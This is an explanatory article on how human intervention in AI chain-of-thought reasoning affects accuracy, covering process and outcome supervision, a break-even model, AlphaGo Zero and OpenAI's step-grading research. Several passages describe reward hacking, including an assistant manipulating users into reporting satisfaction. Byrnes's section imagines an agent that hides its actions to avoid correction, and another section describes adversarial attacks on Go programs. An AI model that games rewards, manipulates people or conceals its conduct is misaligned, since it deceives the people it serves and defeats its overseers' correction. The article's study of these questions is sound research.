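# Human intervention in an AI's intermediate reasoning: when it helps and when it degrades performance

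## What it means to step into an AI's reasoning, and why people disagree about it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can intervene by supplying worked examples for the model to copy, grading single steps, editing the text while the model is still producing it, or replacing the answer with their own. Researchers disagree about how such guidance affects the quality of the answers. Some hold that it keeps a model near human level on tasks where the model could do better. Others hold that reasoning people can read and correct is more accurate, and that people need it to check what a powerful system is doing.

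### How a model comes to reason in writing

A grade-school math problem illustrates intermediate reasoning. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? A model without a chain of thought outputs a number immediately, while a model with one first writes that three outings at two masks each make six masks a day, then that two days make twelve, and then answers 12.

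Researchers first got this behaviour by showing the model an example. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) put a worked solution to a problem about tennis balls before a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example gave only the final answer, but when the example included the working, it wrote out the subtraction and the addition and got the correct answer, 9.

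A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Most of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries, gets a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes one such recipe. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and a simple rule checks each final answer. The training program then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at the mask problem end in 12 and score 1, while the other 12 score 0 (ignoring a separate reward for correct formatting). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.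 Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. Nobody tells the model how to reason, but if attempts that double-check a line reach 12 more often, double-checking becomes more common.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) distinguishes outcome supervision, which looks only at the final answer, from process supervision, which gives feedback on each intermediate step. The mask problem comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), in which Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a model at DeepMind on final answers alone. The model's solution reached six masks a day, stated that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied six by two to get 12. Outcome supervision gives that solution full marks, but a person grading the steps would mark the second line wrong.

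Outcome supervision needs much less human labelling. Uesato and colleagues counted one to four tokens (words or pieces of words) per question for a final answer, against hundreds for a written solution. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of how developers train AI agents, adds that final answers can usually be judged against a clear standard, while step grades are subjective and inconsistent. But outcome supervision gives only one mark for a whole chain of thought, however long, as *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) points out. Because human grades are scarce, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score a grader would give. Any flawed scoring rule can lead to reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting the flaws instead of doing the task. For instance, if graders favour tidy-looking steps, a model can learn to write steps that look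 tidy but aren't correct.

### Where people can act

An intervention, in what follows, is any human act that changes a model's reasoning, in training or in use. People have six main places to do it:

- Demonstrations. Someone writes out the mask solution properly, and the model learns to imitate it. This usually happens early in training.
- Grades on steps. Someone marks the "2 days in a day" line as wrong, and training makes such lines rarer, either directly or through a reward model.
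- Rewards on the reasoning text. Developers score a property of the writing itself. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language, so a solution that drifts from English into Chinese earns less.
- Edits during a run. Someone stops the model after "six masks a day", inserts or deletes a line, and lets it carry on.
- Corrections in conversation. The model has answered, the user objects to the second line, and the model writes a new solution.
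- Overruling. The user ignores the model's 12 and writes down another number. The chain of thought stays as it was, but the person has replaced the conclusion that it led to.

Edits during a run are the least familiar of these. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) gives the obvious motive: a user watching a long computation may spot a flaw in the reasoning, or in the original request, and want to correct it before the run ends. OpenAI now documents a way for programs to add instructions to its GPT-6 Astra model while it is still responding. Researchers also insert text into a model's reasoning to test two abilities. Recoverability is how often the model still reaches the right answer after the inserted text misleads it, and guidability is how often it solves a problem it normally fails when given correct partial reasoning to build on.

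Reading a model's reasoning is different from intervening in it. Someone who reads the mask solution and notices the odd line about days has not yet affected the answer. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a chain of thought what the model is doing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that makes a model's chain of thought more informative to an observer. Such training is an intervention, even if everyone who later looks at the text only reads it.

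### The ceiling argument

1. A model that learns by imitating human reasoning can become about as good as its examples, and no better.
2. A human grader rewards steps that the grader understands, and so rejects good steps that the grader does not understand.
3. Therefore a system made to follow human reasoning cannot get far beyond human performance.

This argument goes back to a short essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). It concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually win by a large margin, though researchers keep being tempted to build in human knowledge. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) applied this idea to language models. It imagines a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical event by spirits. A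 model trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago might explain it by God, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's laws. People got past each of these ways of thinking by making and testing hypotheses, which imitation alone doesn't provide. DeepSeek similarly said it left human examples out of one of its training runs because they cap performance.

Silver and Sutton object to grading based on what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. They write that relying on it usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling", because the model cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue.

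Silver and Sutton's first premise is only about imitation in isolation, and one of their own examples started from human work. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, with a checking program accepting or rejecting each new proof. Silver and Sutton also want people to stay involved. When a person eats a cake and reports whether it was good, they call that a grounded reward, but an expert's judgment of the recipe on paper does not count as one. So their argument applies mainly to human verdicts about steps, and much less to human reports about results.

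There is some evidence for the second premise, most of it indirect. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic proof grader with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. Average grades matched closely, with correlations of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, but the automatic grader was occasionally too harsh on correct but unconventional solutions. This only suggests what human graders might do. Human graders also disagree with each other, even on much easier problems. Uesato and colleagues had two people grade each solution to their grade-school problems. For one model trained on final answers, the share of correct-answer solutions containing a bad step was 7.9% if both graders had to object, and 31.7% if one objection was enough.

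### The audit argument

1. A correct final answer can rest on wrong steps, and a check of the answer alone does not reveal them.
2. A reviewer who checks each step can catch such errors.
3. Nobody can correct reasoning that nobody can read.
4. Therefore a model whose reasoning people can read and correct is more accurate, and people can audit it.

The best early numbers for the first two premises come from the experiment with the masks. Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained on final answers with one trained to imitate full human solutions. The two models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%), but among solutions with correct answers, 19.8% of the first model's contained a bad step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. The best system, which added reward models, lowered this figure to 3.4%, compared with 14.0% in earlier work by others. The team acknowledges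 that disagreements among the graders make these figures noisy.

This supports the argument in part. Imitating human steps improved the model's steps but hardly improved its final answers, so whether it became "more accurate" depends on which of the two is measured. Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right agreed with the human step grades 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step was easier for the model than working out the answer. If so, some of the benefit of step-checking is available without human step grades, though they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad process can be an effective way to get a high score.

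OpenAI argued for process supervision partly on safety grounds. Process supervision directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision may reward a process that nobody would approve of and that is harder to scrutinise. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reflects the same idea. This joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere calls the readable chain of thought a "new and fragile opportunity" in its subtitle.

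*Monitorability Is Trainable* distinguishes three ways a chain of thought can fail an observer. It can omit what the observer needs, contain it in a form that is hard to understand, or state it plainly to an observer who still draws the wrong conclusion. Omission is the worst of these for someone trying to correct the reasoning, because even a skilled reader cannot recover what is absent. The extreme case is latent reasoning, in which intermediate computation stays as numbers inside the network and never becomes text. Uesato and colleagues caution that even in an ordinary chain of thought, the written steps do not necessarily represent what the network computes.

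The two positions conflict here. Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for a machine to reason in, and they expect more efficient ones, some of them using continuous quantities. If machines switched to such media, auditors would lose the text they read. The two camps do partly agree on one point. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that people must understand a task before they can demonstrate or select good steps, which is most of what the ceiling argument's second premise needs. Both arguments can be sound, for different reviewers on different problems. The value of intervening then depends on how often a given reviewer repairs a step and how often the same reviewer ruins one.

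### A break-even model

The model that follows is this reference's own illustration, with round numbers in place of measurements. A model's step is right with probability p. A reviewer flags wrong steps at rate h, and repairs a flagged wrong step at rate c. The reviewer also raises false alarms, judging a right step to be wrong, at rate f, and spoils a right step flagged in this way at rate d. Review helps when

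(1 − p) · h · c > p · f · d

and the two sides balance at p = hc / (hc + fd). Take h = 0.6, c = 0.7, f = 0.08 and d = 0.5. This reviewer catches most errors and rarely objects to a good step. The table follows 1,000 steps by a middling model and 1,000 by a very good one.

| | p = 0.80 | p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps before review | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong steps that the reviewer repairs | 84 | 8 |
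| Right steps before review | 800 | 980 |
| Right steps that the reviewer spoils | 32 | 39 |
| Net change in right steps | +52 | −31 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to about 85% in the first case and falls from 98% to about 95% in the second. The break-even point is near p = 0.91. The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but the better model leaves fewer errors to fix and more good work to damage. At p = 0.98, the reviewer raises about 90 flags, and 78 of them are false alarms. The education company MagicSchool had this problem with the AI judges that check its products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that once real failures became rare, a false-positive rate as low as 1% was enough for false alarms to outnumber them.

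*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) already does this arithmetic, combining flagging and repairing into a single correction rate, and false alarms and spoiling into a single corruption rate. To break even, the correction rate must be p/(1 − p) times the corruption rate, where p is the share of answers the model gets right. That ratio is 3 when the model is right 75% of the time and 19 when it is right 95% of the time. At 95%, a reviewer who corrupts more than one right answer in 19 does net harm even if they fix every error.

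Most of the data that fit this pattern come from models revising answers with no person involved. Reitich revisits a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 grade-school problems and fell from 191 right to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the review fixed nine at most and must have spoiled between 8 and 17. In a variant that left alone any answers already known to be right, the score rose to 195. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested self-revision on 29 models. Llama-3.1-8B, on grade-school mathematics, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, on yes-or-no reading questions, each fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The small model spoiled 19.1% of its right answers but still gained 25.5 points, because it started at about 17% correct. The large one spoiled only 5.4% but lost 1.1 points, because it started at about 89%.

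Whether an intervention helps also depends on its timing. In *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026), prolonging a model's reasoning raised accuracy if the model had not yet reached a correct answer and lowered it if the model already had. Someone who cannot tell whether the model has reached a correct answer will therefore sometimes help and sometimes do harm. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), Teo, Jain and colleagues had AI teachers watch a small student model solve problems, revealing its reasoning 50 characters at a time. The teachers stepped in on 90% of problems. Of their interventions, 25.5% turned a wrong answer right and 5.4% turned a right answer wrong, a net gain for a student that was right only 43% of the time unaided. Teachers who first saw the whole attempt, and whether it was correct, stepped in on 54% of problems and turned a right answer wrong only 1.2% of the time.

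Two studies help show whether the rates in the table are realistic for human reviewers. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked undergraduates to check plain-text solutions to grade-school problems. The students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and found the exact wrong step 66.1% of the time, so h = 0.6 is plausible for easy material. However, nine in ten of the solutions contained an error, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms. *EduPanel* (2026) measured both detection and false-alarm rates by having experts check an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. Using those two figures in the model, with c and d unchanged, lowers break-even from 0.91 to 0.86. The experts also rarely changed their own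 ratings after spotting a problem, which suggests that catching an error and repairing it are separate skills.

Harder problems lower p, which favours review, but they also lower the reviewer's chances of seeing an error (h) and knowing how to correct it (c). If h fell to 0.3 and c to 0.4, with false alarms unchanged, break-even would fall to 0.75. Reviewing hard problems also takes a lot of time. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a collection of step-by-step grades on very difficult mathematics, 52 annotators took an average of 90 minutes to grade one model response, and reviewing it took another 63 minutes. Of the annotators, 35 had graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field.

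One of Reitich's experiments gives an idea of what happens when the helper is weaker than the one it helps, though here too both were models. On 500 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2 alone scored 83.8% and Mistral alone scored 34.6%. Mistral's score rose to 85.2% when it was shown Llama's worked solutions. When Llama was shown Mistral's, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but abandoned 114 of its 419 right ones, and its score fell to 67.4%.

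## AlphaGo Zero: learning Go without human moves

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capturing stones by surrounding them and trying to control more of the board than the opponent. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and then Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo first learned by copying human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), started with only the rules, and after three days of practice it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. This result directly supports the ceiling argument, though other parts of the evidence are stronger than the score.

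### How the two programs learned

The original AlphaGo had two neural networks. A policy network gave each possible move a probability, and a value network estimated who was winning. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* describes how DeepMind first trained the program to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then used reinforcement learning, with the program playing against itself.

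AlphaGo Zero skipped the demonstrations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that starts with random settings and improves by going round a loop:

1. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, plus a number between −1 and +1 that estimates who will win.
2. A tree search explores 1,600 possible continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and ends up favouring some moves over others.
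3. The program plays one of the moves that the search favours, and repeats the process until the game ends. The rules then determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's preferences and its estimate moves towards the actual result.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games.

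The second step is where the moves get better. As the search works its way down a continuation, it picks the move with the highest Q + U at each position. Q is the average estimate of the positions that the move has led to so far, and

U = k · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here P is the network's probability for the move and k is a constant. U is large for moves that the network rates as probable and for moves that the search has hardly tried. In an invented example, the network gives move A 60% and move B 10%. After 100 continuations, 80 have gone through A, with an average estimate of 0.10, and 5 through B, with an average of 0.05. With k = 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17 and B scores 0.05 + 0.17 = 0.22, so the search tries B next, despite its lower probability. If B keeps turning out well, it might collect 1,000 of the 1,600 visits. The network's training target for B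 would then be 62.5%, up from the 10% it first gave the move.

Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, along with a penalty that discourages extreme network settings:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first term compares the network's estimate v with the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second compares the network's move probabilities p with π, the share of the search's visits that went to each move.

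The network plays far better with search than without it. The final network rated 3,055 Elo without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Each round of training brings the network's play closer to that of the search, and the improved network then makes the search stronger. A collection of human games can't provide this continuing improvement because its quality stays the same throughout training.

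### The same network, trained on human games

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture on games from KGS, an online Go server. They used the same formula, but the target put 100% of the probability on the move the human had played, and the term for predicting the winner had a hundredth of the weight.

They tested both networks on professional games. The human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, and the self-taught network's in 49.0%. As players, though, the two came out the other way round. The human-trained player was stronger at the start, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger overall. (The paper shows this gap only on a graph. Silver and colleagues also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but their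 own table gives it the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177.)

This is the cleanest evidence for the ceiling argument because the two networks differed in little besides the source of their training targets. It also bears on the argument's second premise, since anyone who had graded the networks on how well they agreed with professionals would have chosen the weaker player. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in its training.

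A weakness of the comparison is that amateurs played the KGS games. A network trained on professional games might have plateaued at a higher level.

The matches against earlier versions are more famous but harder to interpret:

| Opponent | How the opponent learned | AlphaGo Zero's training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, human games only | Imitation | Under 24 hours | AlphaGo Zero overtakes it |
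| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Human games, then self-play | 36 hours | AlphaGo Zero overtakes it |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | 72 hours | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Human games, then self-play | 40 days, with a larger network | 89–11 |

AlphaGo Lee had an older network design than AlphaGo Zero. When Silver and colleagues tested the design changes separately, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging AlphaGo Lee's two networks into one added around 600 more. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. The two gains may not simply add together, but better engineering could explain most of that gap, so training without human games may explain little of it.

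AlphaGo Master is a fairer opponent because it shared AlphaGo Zero's architecture, learning algorithm and search. But it also used input features designed by people, so the 89–11 score doesn't isolate the effect of the human games either. Master is also hard to reconcile with the strong form of the ceiling argument, because it began by imitating people and then went far beyond them. The human-trained network was held back because it had only human moves to learn from.

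### Why it worked in Go

Go suits this method unusually well. Its rules are exact, so the search can work out where any sequence of moves leads without trying it in the world. Every finished game has a winner, which a program can identify without human judgement. AlphaGo Zero could also practise quickly, playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days and 29 million in the 40-day run. People still supplied the rules, a scoring method, a network designed for the grid, and the fact that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent to the original.

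Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that the method would not work on problems without "a clear objective function". In Scientific American's *AI versus AI* (2017), he gave robotics and natural-language understanding as examples. DeepSeek-R1 later applied the same idea to written reasoning and showed that he was too pessimistic about language, at least where a program can check the answer. His objection still holds for questions whose answers nobody can score reliably.

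### Theorem proving, with and without human proofs

Formal mathematics has exact rules, and a computer can determine with certainty whether a proof is correct by checking every step. But practice is less productive than in Go, because a program may learn nothing from a failed attempt at a proof, whereas even a game between two terrible players has a winner to learn from.

*Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues, 2019) tested how much human proofs matter in this setting. The program proved statements from a library covering topics such as topology and calculus. At each step it chose a proof technique and picked useful earlier theorems from about 10,000 candidates. The team trained it on 10,214 theorems and tested it on 3,225 others. Some versions learned from human proofs, some from proofs the program had found itself, and some from both.

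Self-teaching stalled almost immediately because the program found too few proofs to learn from. The team then added an exploration aid that suggests earlier theorems that share symbols with the statement to be proved, giving rare symbols more weight. After a successful proof, the system removes any suggestions the proof didn't need, so the program doesn't learn to use them.

| Training | Proved by the final version | Proved at any point in training |
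|---|---|---|
| Human proofs only | 49.95% | not reported |
| Self-teaching, no exploration aid | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| Self-teaching with the aid | 56.3% | 64.2% |
| Human proofs and self-teaching, no aid | 59.5% | 68.2% |
| Human proofs and self-teaching, with the aid | 59.9% | 69.1% |

As in Go, self-teaching beat pure imitation, but the best system used both, and human proofs made up 70% of its training data throughout. The gap between 59.9% and 56.3% is modest, at about 116 theorems. One training run took over 25 years of processor time, so there was little room to repeat the experiment and see how much the figures vary. The 7% result is harder to attribute to chance. The program learned where to look from human proofs, and without them it needed a hint from another source, which people had also designed. Bansal and colleagues note that learning programs for games with far more possible actions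 than Go still relied on human imitation for the same reason.

### Blind spots in self-taught players

Self-taught Go programs have a weakness that human players can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns through self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. They trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, using at most 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play better than the best humans, but it lost to human amateurs.

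The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its winning chances at above 99%, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. More search makes the attack less effective but doesn't stop it. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million continuations per move. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and, with no computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

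KataGo's developers responded by intervening in its training. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its practice games from hand-written positions based on the attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning at normal settings. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against the patched program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to fix the problem by putting a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A newly trained attacker still beat it in 81% of games, with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. A different type of neural network had the same flaw. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistakes.

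Training on human games might not have prevented this. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw, so such rings are probably rare in ordinary play. But the case complicates the break-even model, which treats p as a single number. In most positions, a person who changed KataGo's move would make it worse, but when one of these rings forms, an amateur can see the danger while KataGo is almost certain that it is winning. A reviewer who could tell the two kinds of position apart would help even a program far stronger than any human.

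### From Go to a general lesson

Sutton used Go as one of his main examples in "The Bitter Lesson". He describes the same pattern in chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. He says built-in knowledge always helps at first, but progress then levels off. The human-trained Go network followed a similar pattern in about a day, leading at first and then falling behind. Sutton wants AI systems that "can discover like we can", and thinks building in human discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works.

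However, Sutton mainly objects to knowledge that researchers write into a program by hand. Learning from human examples is different because it is a general method that improves with more computing power. The theorem-proving results are also awkward for his argument, since a hand-designed hint raised self-teaching from 7% to 56%. Sutton could reply that this is the short-term help he describes and that a large enough search would eventually make the hint unnecessary, but the experiment was too small to test that.

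The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scaling has kept outperforming other approaches. He argues that this lesson holds when a problem is similar enough to search and learning, but that nobody has worked out which problems qualify or what to do about the rest.

Silver and Sutton partly concede this in "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They write that programs like AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, did not progress from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones, and that training on human text then produced much more general systems but lost the ability to discover knowledge independently. To combine generality with discovery, they propose grounded rewards (like the cake-eater's report) taken from measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam marks. Users would choose the goal, and their feedback would adjust which measurements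 count, but the machine would do its own reasoning. Silver has since started a company to build what *Learning from experience* (2026) describes as an endlessly learning superintelligence.

Silver and Sutton admit that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts by itself for long periods, and that an agent may be harder to interpret if it abandons human ways of thinking. They respond that people can correct a badly chosen reward gradually as they notice problems, though they don't claim that this guarantees good behaviour.

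The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes rejects that answer in *“The Era of Experience” Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025). He agrees that agents trained on their own experience will become very powerful, but disputes that people will be able to steer them. For example, a fitness assistant rewarded for the user's step count could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker. Developers now deal with such reward hacking by switching the system off, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to work until a system plans well enough to foresee the correction and avoid it, for instance by hiding what it is doing. He also thinks the ceiling argument omits a benefit of human data. A language model picks up much of its behaviour, including ordinary kindness, from human text, and an agent that learned only from rewards would lack that source.

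## OpenAI's step-by-step grading of mathematics

A mathematics solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (preprint 2023; conference paper by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) tested whether human grades on individual steps would help. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition-style questions with short answers that a program can check. People graded about 800,000 steps, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the grades to choose among solutions written by a version of GPT-4. This reward model chose a correct solution for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. This is the strongest early evidence that human judgement of single steps helps.

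### How people graded the steps

GPT-4 wrote its solutions one step per line. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, and neutral if it was doubtful, such as a valid step that led nowhere. Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method. This weakens the ceiling argument a little, since a labeller could accept an unusual method as long as each step made sense.

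For roughly the first 5% of the labels, labellers compared several possible next steps and could write their own if all of them were bad. Some solutions got stuck in neutral steps that sounded reasonable but barely advanced, while others needed constant correction. OpenAI then switched to complete solutions, which labellers read only as far as the first wrong step. The paper gives no scores for the early phase, so it is only anecdotal evidence against having people steer a model line by line.

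Before the second phase, each labeller had to grade 30 test questions, and OpenAI admitted only those who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. It kept mixing in test questions afterwards and removed labellers whose work got worse. Of about 1.09 million raw labels, 800,000 were usable, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Most of the solutions OpenAI showed to human graders had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, so the model had scored at least one bad step too highly. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

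### From grades to a choice

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. To make one, OpenAI trained a copy of GPT-4 to predict the label that a person would give after each line. The model scores a whole solution by multiplying together its estimated probability that each step is correct, counting neutral steps as correct. Three steps at 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97 give 0.90, but if the middle step drops to 0.10, the solution scores less than 0.10. The rule slightly penalises length, so ten steps at 0.98 score 0.82 and twenty score 0.67.

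An invented example shows how this differs from outcome supervision. One solution simplifies 16/64 by dividing the top and bottom by 16, and another does it by crossing out the two sixes.

| | Divide by 16 | Cross out the sixes |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Outcome supervision | Correct | Correct |
| Human label on the key step | Positive | Negative |
| Possible process score | 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.94 | 0.99 × 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.04 |

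Outcome supervision accepts both solutions, as it accepted the faulty face-mask solution. A model that learned to cross out digits would turn 36/64 into 3/4, but the correct answer is 9/16.

Solutions that reach the right answer but contain a bad step are more common on harder problems. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of model-written solutions with human-marked errors, 3.5% of right-answer solutions to grade-school problems contained a bad step. The share was 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on a set of olympiad problems and 51.8% on the still harder Omni-MATH.

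### The scores

The solver generated 1,860 candidate solutions for each of 500 test problems. The process reward model selected the solution it scored highest, as did an outcome reward model trained only to predict whether the final answer was right. Majority voting, the simplest method, took the most common final answer. Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 candidates per question on physics, chemistry and mathematics exams that were too new to be in the solver's training data.

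| Method of choosing | 500 MATH problems | 234 recent exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the process reward model solved 29 more problems than the outcome reward model and 43 more than voting. Its lead grew with the number of candidate solutions. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse as candidates were added, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it could rate above the correct ones.

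One trigonometry problem shows the method at its best. The solver got it right in only 0.1% of attempts, or about two of the 1,860 candidates, but the process reward model still selected a valid solution. Voting would almost certainly have missed it. The reward model also missed some plausible errors, including one in a problem where Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up as they began. The solution counted five ways for this to happen, one per colour, but did not account for Bob having two balls of the colour Alice had moved.

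The main comparison was not quite fair, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge, because the outcome reward model was trained on at least ten times as many solutions, and a different mix of them. They therefore ran a controlled comparison with small models, using the large process reward model instead of human graders to label the solutions. The small reward models were all trained on the same solutions, and only the labels differed. Those trained on step labels did better at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

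OpenAI's researchers attribute the advantage of step-by-step grading to easier credit assignment, the task of working out which steps caused a failure. On a hard problem, nearly every attempt contains a mistake somewhere, so labelling the whole attempt "wrong" adds little information. Step labels also show how much of the attempt was correct and where it first failed. The controlled experiment supports this explanation well, but it is weaker evidence about human judgement, because its labels came from a model trained on human labels rather than directly from people.

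### The "negative alignment tax"

An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up to make a system safer. OpenAI announced that process supervision has a negative alignment tax in mathematics, meaning that it improves both safety and performance. If so, developers would have no commercial reason to avoid it. OpenAI said nobody knew how far the result would generalise beyond mathematics.

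The experiment measured only the second half of this claim. The first half, about safety, rests on the argument that rewarding steps people approve of produces reasoning people can follow. But a program graded the chosen solutions by their final answers alone, so a solution that got the right answer by crossing out the sixes would have counted as a success. The paper doesn't report how often the chosen solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

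The earlier DeepMind study by Uesato and colleagues did measure this on grade-school problems, and it also used reward models to train the solver. Every system in the table wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a reward model helped choose one.

| How the solver learned | Reward model learned from | Wrong final answers | Bad step among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, then rewards for right answers | Final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
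| Five worked examples, then rewards from the reward model | Final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Thousands of human solutions | Final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Thousands of human solutions | Human step grades | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then rewards from the reward model | Final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then rewards from the reward model | Human step grades | 12.9% | 3.8% |

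Human step grades made almost no difference here. The last two systems performed about equally on both measures, given how noisy the figures are. Human solutions improved the reasoning a great deal compared with the first row, but the system in the second row achieved most of that improvement with five human examples and a reward model trained without step grades.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* attributes the disagreement with DeepMind's results to scale. DeepMind had step grades on 1,560 solutions, about a fiftieth as many as OpenAI had. In OpenAI's controlled experiment too, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the advantage appeared as the number of step grades grew. OpenAI's harder problems probably also mattered, since right answers with bad steps are more common on hard problems. Both explanations are plausible, but together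 they mean the benefit depends on a very large amount of human work.

Uesato and colleagues offer a sensible rule of thumb, which is to use outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success and process feedback for other tasks. For example, an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction might manipulate people into saying they are satisfied.

### How far the result reaches

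Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used the grades only to choose among finished solutions, and deliberately did not train the solver on them. This matters a lot in the break-even model, because a false alarm on one correct solution usually does no harm when the pool contains other correct solutions. The experiment therefore shows that human step grades can find good reasoning, but it doesn't show what happens when a model trains on them. Choosing among solutions also can't produce one that the solver never writes.

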